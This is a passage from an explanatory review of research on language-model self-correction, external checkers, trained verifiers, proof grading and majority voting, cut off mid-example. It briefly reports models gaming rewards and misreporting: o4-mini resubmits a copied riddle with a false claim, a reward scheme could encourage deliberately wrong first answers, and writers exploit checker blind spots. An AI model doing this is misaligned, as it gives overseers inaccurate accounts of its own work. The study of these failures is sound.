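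Models rarely recovered silently from their own mistakes this way. In ordinary GSM8K responses, one model reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right final answer in 1.9% of cases, and the other three did so in 0.5% or less. These recoveries followed about 5% to 11% of wrong conclusions. Adding the vector on ordinary benchmarks brought small and inconsistent gains. The largest was for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, from 46.7% to 53.3%, or only two more of the 30 problems. The same model's rise from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K is hard to trust because it scored 96% on that benchmark elsewhere in the study.

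Detecting an error internally may also do little to help a model fix it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong. For one small model, given a random wrong response and a random right one, the classifier identified the wrong one 95% of the time. But steering the model with the classifier's signal gained at most 4 points, and using the signal to pick from 12 responses did worse than a majority vote. Copying activations from a right response into a wrong one didn't help and often lowered accuracy.

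Yuan and colleagues ran these repair attempts on non-reasoning models, so their results don't directly contradict those of Phan and colleagues. The two signals may also be different. A model that makes a slip in adding 3 + 4 can easily correct it, while one that doesn't know how to solve a problem may only detect that the problem is hard.

### When there is no single right answer

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing ones. These questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Three language models judged the new questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The model that wrote it then explained what had gone wrong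 and tried again. Because the judges had already identified the failures, this task was easier than finding them unaided.

The pass rate rose from 23% to 44% after a retry, but 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as the original. Since a few faults were very common, about 75% would have matched by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having another try. This fits the results well when models had to invent questions, where about 13% of retries passed, compared with 17% of first attempts. When models could adapt existing trick questions from outside the test, 44% of retries passed, compared with 29% of first attempts, so the rejection did seem to help. But simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection.

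Reasoning models did no better at this than the others, and both groups gained about 22 points on average. In one case, o4-mini's reasoning included the rule against copying and the false claim that a well-known riddle about lily pads wasn't in the test. After the judges rejected the riddle, o4-mini submitted it again with the same justification.

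## What changes when the verdict comes from outside the model?

A model that checks its own answer uses the same knowledge that produced the answer, and often repeats the same misreading of the question. External feedback comes from another source, such as a test, a database or a proof checker.

An outside verdict can change which answers the revision loop returns. If a checker accepts every right answer and the loop stops as soon as an answer passes, revision can't change a right answer, so the corruption rate is zero. If the checker also rejects every wrong answer, everything it accepts is right. Strictly, soundness is only the second property, but the "sound" checkers in the next experiment have both. An oracle label has the same effect, but a checking program can also check answers, such as plans or graph colourings, to new problems.

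External feedback can also contain information the model lacked. For the pencil answer of 59, a bare verdict of "wrong" rules out only that number. An error message might add that the calculation used 1 pencil per pupil instead of 3. A corrected fact would state that the school gave away 75 pencils, which leaves the model one subtraction to do.

### Planning and formal puzzles

Stechly and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback to GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four types: graph colouring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words such as "succumb".

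After each attempt, either GPT-4 or an ordinary program checked the answer. GPT-4 then tried again, for up to 15 rounds, with its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt. In other runs, GPT-4 got only the original question each time and kept trying until the program accepted an answer.

| Problems | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program gives first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks | Vote over 15 answers |
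|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of how well GPT-4 judges answers, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques often mentioned links that weren't in the network. It judged much better in the Game of 24, where it accepted 79% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. But only 5% of its first answers were correct, so at those rates it would approve about four correct answers and ten wrong ones in 100 first attempts.

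When the program checked the answers, accuracy rose on all four kinds of problem. On three of them, the content of the feedback made little difference, and fresh attempts did about as well as revision. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. With 25 fresh attempts, accuracy was 42% in the Game of 24 and 44% on graph colouring.

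The Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion. Pointing out the first faulty move to GPT-4 raised its accuracy from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. The same kind of feedback didn't help on Mystery Blocksworld, so GPT-4 may have needed some grasp of the task to use it.

### When the model still makes the final decision

A tool can give accurate feedback while the model decides when to stop revising. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models translate problems into answer set programming, a language for writing down facts, rules and constraints. The problems included logic grids, unusual Sudoku puzzles and reasoning with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". A solver then searched for a solution that satisfied the program. The model received the solver's output and replied with either PASS, which ended the loop, or UPDATE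 and a rewritten program.

Average accuracy rose from 54.6% with the first program to 78.0% with revisions, and the models made about two revisions per problem. The reasoning model o4-mini improved from 36.6% to 82.3%. DeepSeek V3, the only non-reasoning model, made the most revisions but improved only from 31.5% to 45.0%. These results compare revision with no revision at all, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the solver's feedback and how much from extra attempts.

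The feedback worked best on errors that the solver could detect. On the grid and Sudoku puzzles, the four reasoning models' first programs contained 360 syntax errors, and revision reduced these to 18. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127, probably because fixing the syntax exposed other mistakes. If a model translated the pencil problem into a program that subtracts 25 from 84, the solver would return 59 without reporting an error. The number of programs with no solution fell only from 116 to 104. In those cases, the solver's output didn't show which constraint was wrong.

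The models also approved wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 989 answers, of which 50 (5%) were wrong. DeepSeek V3 approved 667, of which 249 (37%) were wrong. Ishay and Lee call these percentages false-accept rates, but they are shares of the approved answers, not of the wrong answers. The 5% makes Gemini look like a better checker than it was. Gemini approved an answer on all but 11 of the 1,000 problems, so it failed on at most 61, and on 50 of those it had approved a wrong answer.

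When the model makes the decision, it can also change right answers to wrong ones. On one set of problems with exceptions, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.8% after revision.

### Flagging an error or supplying the fact

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, a program extracted claims such as molecular formulas from a model's reasoning and looked them up in scientific databases. If a claim didn't match, the model received the database value and tried again. Across four models, this cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. The program caught 82% of the wrong formulas, and the models repaired 97% of those. For the other kinds of claim, the models also repaired at least 80% of the errors the program caught.

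Detection was much harder for formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The program caught only 19% of wrong values. Adding a second detector, which flagged a value if repeated samples disagreed, raised the share caught to about 94%, but the error rate didn't fall. The second detector gave the model no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again.

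The detector also flagged many right answers, including 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's, so that 46% isn't a clean repair rate. Still, it fits the simple explanation that a model can't recall a number it never learned, even when a program clearly marks its first answer wrong. Self-critique without the databases made the results worse, correcting 35 formation energies but changing 55 correct ones to wrong values.

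The high repair rates mostly show that models will copy a value they are given, so errors in the check are dangerous. One database listed calculated values for band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. Calculated band gaps tend to be 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured ones. A simple comparison with the database flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct measured values. Automatic correction would probably have replaced most of those 107 with worse numbers.

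A checker can also miss errors for trivial reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the checker caught almost none of these errors because it couldn't read the subscript characters the model used.

### Why good feedback isn't always enough

An explanation can be more useful than a bare verdict without giving away the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models use such explanations. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation, and the model could try again up to ten times.

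Feedback with explanations worked better than just the word "wrong". After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 96.5% on GPQA with explanations, compared with about 47% and 86% without them. The 86% is surprisingly low, because a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one of the four by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues observed that on other multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two options even after feedback had ruled them out.

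They also estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below this target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. A language model classified Claude 3.7's remaining errors and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to resistance to feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

"Resistance" is a slightly misleading name, because the category covers any failure to use clear feedback. A model may understand the explanation and still be unable to do the calculation. This probably happened in an artificial multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, where no model scored above 20%. But being unable to calculate doesn't explain why a model would repeat a rejected option.

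Raising the temperature after each failure helped little. It worked better to generate 25 answers, discard any the model had already tried, and pick one of the rest at random, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Jiang and colleagues found no link between resistance and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Seeing old answers in the prompt may draw a model back to them, which would also help explain why fresh attempts did so well in Stechly and colleagues' experiment.

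### Checks that accept wrong answers

Most programs come with tests that cover only some inputs, so an incorrect program can pass. As the retry formula implies, these false acceptances limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes. Stroebl and colleagues measured this by using HumanEval's original tests to accept programs and a much larger set of tests to check whether they were correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

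Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of them, even the programs that passed were less likely to be right than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. If wrong programs do even more harm, it can be best to make no attempts.

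The problem came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit on performance. People wrote the tests in this experiment. Tests written by a model, as in Reflexion, may be less reliable and could also reject correct programs.

Another language model can act as the checker when no test exists, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of GSM8K solutions by Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of wrong solutions. But it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about one in seven correct ones.

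Statistics based on a checker's verdicts also miss the errors it accepts. While Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, the judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a checker can be much more reliable. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that does this. Barring bugs, it accepts only valid proofs, so the accepted proofs are equally trustworthy however many attempts a model makes.

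In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic used Lean to check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Over 11 days, dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of his proof into about 13 million lines of Lean. They generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

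Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which people wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, while agents broke the proof into smaller statements. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and Lean then checked each proof. The reviews saved effort because a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Such a mistake could waste time, but Lean would still reject an invalid proof.

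During the run, the software checked each theorem separately, assuming the other theorems its proof used, so two theorems that relied on each other could both have passed. A final check recompiled all 29,511 theorems and ruled out circular arguments. Another program confirmed that the goal matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would pass.

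When a statement is true but isn't the intended one, the mistake is harder to notice because the proof passes. Of about 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the classification's infinite families, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked that part. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

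Even a valid formal proof of a correctly formalized statement doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. A model translating a proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with a valid one, leaving the error in the version that people read.

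## Can training make a model a reliable checker of its own work?

Few of the models described in earlier sections as failing to correct themselves had been trained to do so. Since 2024, several groups have trained models to revise their answers, to judge them, or both. This training makes models better at these tasks, but ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method) often show that much of the gain comes from better first answers.

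### Teaching a model to revise

The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to collect examples of it doing so and train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), before developing their own method, SCoRe. They had the model solve a MATH problem, then instructed it to correct any error in its solution without telling it whether there was one.

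| Training | First answer | After revision | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
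| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

In the first kind of imitation training, every example began with a wrong answer, so the model was never trained to leave a right answer unchanged. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same helped the model keep right answers but made it revise too rarely. Kumar and colleagues compared the text of first and second attempts and found that models trained by imitation often made trivial edits or none.

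Rewarding the model for a correct second answer improved both answers but didn't widen the gap between them. The model could earn the same reward by correcting a bad first answer or by giving a good one and repeating it, and it learned to do the latter.

Another problem with imitation was that the example mistakes came from the model before training, and its mistakes changed as it learned. It got better at fixing the old mistakes but worse at fixing its new ones. In a programming experiment, imitation raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

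SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training, in two stages. The first stage rewards only the model's second answer to a problem, while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. To increase its reward, the model therefore has to learn to revise its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus equal to a constant α times the change in correctness between them. With α = 2, the second answer receives 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for replacing a right one with a wrong one.

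This bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong and then correct it. Including the reward for the first answer, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. However, SCoRe's first answers on MATH were more accurate than the original model's.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before this training and raised it by 4.4 afterward, so most of the improvement came from no longer making answers worse. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer, scored 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's revised answers scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems out of 500, but required a second call to the model. Revision helped more with programming, where it raised accuracy on HumanEval from 52.4% to 64.6%.

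### Teaching a model to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen 2.5 models to judge answers without rewarding them for solving problems. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program labelled them right or wrong by comparing them with the known answer. The researchers dropped problems on which all eight were wrong and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. The model then received a problem and one of its own answers to it, and earned a reward for a correct verdict.

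Copies of the same models trained for the same 1,000 steps with a reward for solving problems.

| Model and training | Accuracy on six maths tests | Average tokens | Accuracy at judging solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
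| 7 billion parameters, solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check solutions makes a model better at solving problems, but that learning to solve doesn't make it better at checking. When they tested models on solutions written by another model, practice at solving didn't improve the judgement of the two smaller ones, whose accuracy before training was 45.6% and 59.8%. But the largest model started at 64.5% and gained 4.4 points from practice at solving, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from practice at judging. Practice at solving also didn't improve how well the smallest model judged its own answers during training.

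More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solved about as many problems on average as models trained to solve, with far fewer tokens. Results on individual benchmarks sometimes differed widely, though. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher after training to judge than after training to solve on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%), but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). The limit on response length may also have favoured the models trained to judge. After training to solve, the largest model averaged 7,053 tokens on AIME 2024 with a limit of 10,240, so some of its responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

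Chen and colleagues either trained a model to judge first and then to solve, or alternated between the two. Both methods consistently beat training on solving alone.

### Learning from a copy that can see the solution

Training a model on labels of "right" or "wrong" teaches it to reach a verdict but not to find the mistake. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get more detailed training material from the model itself. Two copies of the model review the same attempt. The student is given only the problem and the attempt, while the teacher is also given a reference solution, so it only has to compare two solutions.

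The student writes a review, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A reward also encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student reviews new attempts without a reference solution. Training the student to copy the teacher's reviews brought no improvement, so, as with SCoRe, it seems important that the model learns from text it wrote itself.

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both solver and checker on problems it had rarely or never solved in 32 tries. The solver revised its answer after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds. On the "Hard" problems, which it had solved in fewer than 20% of tries, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained checker and 27.4% with the trained one. On the "Hardest" problems, which it had never solved, the trained checker about doubled final accuracy, to 5.5%. The gain was much larger on the hardest questions from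 SciKnowEval, a science test, where accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

A trained checker could help by stopping the solver at the right time or by giving better advice. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan took the verdicts from oracle labels in every version and varied only the written feedback. Compared with a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong, the untrained model's feedback added 5.2 points on the Hard problems and the trained checker's added another 3.2, so training accounted for less than half of the total gain. The gain can't come from extra attempts alone, because the bare statement also let the solver try again.

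Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside the loop. The checker stayed fixed, and the solver earned a reward if its last answer was right. They started with a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. These are its average scores on the two sets of problems:

| Solver's training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
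| In the loop, reviewing its own answers | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained checker | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The training also improved first attempts, before any review. With the trained checker, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest, while the same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced no gain. However, 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on average came without the trained checker, so practice at revising seems to matter more for first attempts than the quality of the reviews. The trained checker made more difference after 20 rounds, adding about four points.

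### Grading proofs

Training a checker is harder when the task is to write a proof, because a program can't compare a proof with an answer key. Proof checkers such as Lean work only on formal proofs, but mathematicians mostly write theirs in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade and write these informal proofs.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. A checker then learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the expert's.

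With this reward, a checker that gives a bad proof the right score gets the full reward even if the flaws it lists are imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first checker's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of the scores. But the second checker also measured that improvement, so part of it could come from reviews that it rated higher without their being better.

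Next, they trained the proof writer, using the checker's score as its reward. The writer could improve a proof when an outside checker pointed out flaws, but it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the checker easily found mistakes. Shao and colleagues then had it add a review of its own proof, and changed the reward to:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its review)

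The model earns no reward if it presents a worthless proof as perfect. It earns 0.24 if it scores the same proof 0 and describes the flaws accurately. A complete proof with an accurate review earns 1, so the model does best if it finds and repairs flaws before it finishes.

At test time, the model can receive its proof and review in a new prompt and try again, until it gives itself full marks or reaches a limit. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils, with 32 separate runs per problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives these average scores out of 1:

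| Attempts allowed in each run | Average final proof | Proof the model rated best out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The middle and right-hand columns use the same proofs, so the difference between them comes from the model's choice among those proofs, not from more attempts. But Shao and colleagues scored the proofs with their own checker, and they had trained the model to predict that checker's scores. Some of the agreement between the model and the checker may therefore reflect shared mistakes.

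Getting the competition results took far more computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. It then took the 64 best proofs and eight reviews of each, and wrote a new proof from every proof-review pair, or 512 in all. This repeated for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its reviews. If every new proof also gets 64 reviews, a full run takes more than half a million model calls for one problem.

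With this procedure, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's grading of its own work.

### What does a proof checker learn?

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, are more sceptical about what training teaches a checker. They trained a Qwen3 model on proofs graded by people, and the share of its approvals that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on a set of competition proofs. They then tested it on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions to problems with numerical answers. The share of correct approvals rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the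 noise, and the model approved 17% of the right solutions, down from 67% before training.

They suspect that the model had mainly learned to be stricter and to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications, without getting better at the mathematics. Such shortcuts can score well on proof datasets. On one public test, they scored 65%, higher than GPT-4.1, with a rule that rejected any proof whose problem contained the word "triangle" and accepted other proofs only if they contained a line of three dashes.

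### Gold medals without special training

A strict prompt can have much the same effect as training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used only prompts with three commercial models. The model writes a solution and improves it once. A second prompt tells it to act as a strict examiner and list critical errors and gaps in the argument without fixing them. In an optional step, the model removes mistaken complaints from the list. It then revises its solution, and the cycle repeats until the solution passes five examinations or keeps failing.

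The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when MathArena, a group that tests models on competition mathematics, had each choose the best of 32 solutions. MathArena later ran the pipeline with Gemini on a competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

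It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from checking. Gemini's first draft almost always used up its allowance of 32,768 thinking tokens, and the second step gave it another allowance before any checking began. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure "some number of times", and they didn't measure how often the examiner was right. The evidence for the examiner prompt is better. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a prompt from a "Gemini agent", which is MathArena's name for this pipeline. With this prompt, 58% of the untrained model's approvals on the competition proofs were correct, slightly more than after training with the other prompt.

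*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a similar loop in Aletheia, a research system from Google DeepMind. Aletheia returns a solution if its checker finds it correct, sends it to a reviser if the faults are small, and starts over if there is a serious flaw. It can also report that it has failed, which saves researchers from reading bad proofs.

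Gemini Deep Think, the model behind Aletheia, scored 90% on difficult olympiad problems with its largest amount of computation. Aletheia scored slightly higher with less computation. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46% and Deep Think about 38%. These results suggest that Aletheia's gains didn't come just from more attempts, but it can also search the web, so checking may not explain the whole improvement. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia has also solved research problems, including six of the ten in FirstProof, a set of unpublished questions from mathematicians' own work.

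NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO combined training with heavy computation. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release, one trained to imitate proofs and reviews by a DeepSeek model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on proofs. The models wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round. The two further trained versions then each reviewed every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 reviews gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the models wrote 192 revisions of the most promising proofs, for up to eight rounds.

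The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It had generated 707 million tokens when it found the last of the six proofs it submitted, and the full run used 2.31 billion. The reinforcement learning followed DeepSeek's recipe but left out the reward for honest self-assessment, which shows that a system checked by separate reviews can earn a gold medal without that reward.

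Three of the four proofs that earned full marks passed in the first round, before any revision, so for those problems the reviewers helped by picking out a good proof from hundreds of attempts. Tests on 30 other problems suggest that revising proofs using feedback helped more than making the same number of new attempts. When the version trained with reinforcement learning did all the work, a second round of 128 revised proofs increased the number of problems with an accepted proof from 7 to 12. In a separate test, increasing the first round from 128 to 256 attempts raised that number only from 13 to 14. The comparison is rough because the tests used different rules for acceptance and the first left more room for improvement.

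### Mistakes that every reviewer misses

Repeated reviews help only with mistakes that a checker catches at least some of the time. Suppose a checker always misses the flaw in 5% of wrong proofs and has an even chance of catching it in the rest. One review lets through 52.5% of wrong proofs, five let through about 8%, and 64 still let through 5%.

The risk is greatest when one model both writes and reviews the proofs, as in DeepSeek's competition runs and Huang and Yang's pipeline. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* notes that Aletheia's three parts also share a model. Huang and Yang ran two of their models at a temperature of 0.1, which probably made the five examinations more alike and so less useful.

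Moshkov and colleagues tested whether different versions of a model catch each other's mistakes. They used 300 proofs, and three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) acted as a jury to decide which were correct.

| Reviewers | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
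| Imitation | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The imitation-trained version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the version with reinforcement learning rejected six of them. But the trained reviewers differed from the general release mainly in being stricter. With a more lenient rule, they made about as many mistakes as it did. Strictness is still useful in a search, because accepting a wrong proof can end the search, while a correct proof that the reviewer rejects can still be revised or submitted.

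One of the two remaining wrong proofs relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and all 24 reviews from the three versions gave it full marks. The true rate of false acceptance may be higher than 1.1%, because the jury also consists of language models and could make the same mistakes as the reviewers. This happened at the IMO, where NVIDIA's reviewers and the outside jury each gave the submitted proofs for Problems 3 and 6 about four points in total, while the official graders gave them two. The jury's models came from three other companies, so even models from different companies can miss the same errors.

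Training can make a checker's blind spots worse. If the checker's approval is the reward, a proof-writing model may learn to produce the mistakes that the checker misses. Rajput and colleagues saw a judge's estimate of the error rate stay low in this way while the true rate was several times higher. Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this by retraining their checker on new proofs that were hard to check. A program collected many reviews of each proof, had the second checker confirm the reported flaws, and labelled the proof correct if no confirmed flaw remained. This process replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. But if every review missed a proof's flaws, the program would label the proof correct, and the checker would learn to accept those flaws.

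A checker's occasional acceptance of wrong answers also matters more when right answers are rare. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. It solved four open questions on its own, but The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that it got most of the others wrong. Even a good checker could accept more wrong solutions than right ones if very few of the attempted solutions were right.

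## When does majority voting find the right answer?

Majority voting, which needs no checker, finds the right answer if the model gives that answer more often than any single wrong one. This can vary by question, so voting can help the same model on some questions and hurt it on others.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the first theorem about when a majority vote finds the right answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it covers votes between two options. It assumes that each voter has the same chance p of being right and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Adding voters then pushes the chance of a right majority towards 100% if p is above one half, and towards zero if p is below one half.

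With nine voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time with nine voters and about 2% with 101.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters are "notoriously" not independent. They use more defensible assumptions to prove a weaker theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Even this weaker result doesn't always hold for samples from a language model, where a large vote can be less accurate than a small one.

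### The most likely answer wins

When one model answers the same question many times, it is reasonable to assume the answers are independent, because no prompt includes another call's output. Bay and Yearick report that the dependence between attempts at the same problem is close to zero. It is less safe to assume the model is competent, meaning right more often than not, because it might be right 95% of the time on one question and 5% on another.

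*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if a model is more likely to give one answer than any other, that answer eventually takes the lead and keeps it as the number of samples grows, whether it is right or wrong. This is because the share of samples with each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of voting is therefore the share of questions whose most likely answer is correct.

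With more than two possible answers, a plurality is enough to win. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of a right answer on each of two questions. On one, its wrong samples split evenly between three values, with 20% each. On the other, all its wrong samples give the same value. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right this often:

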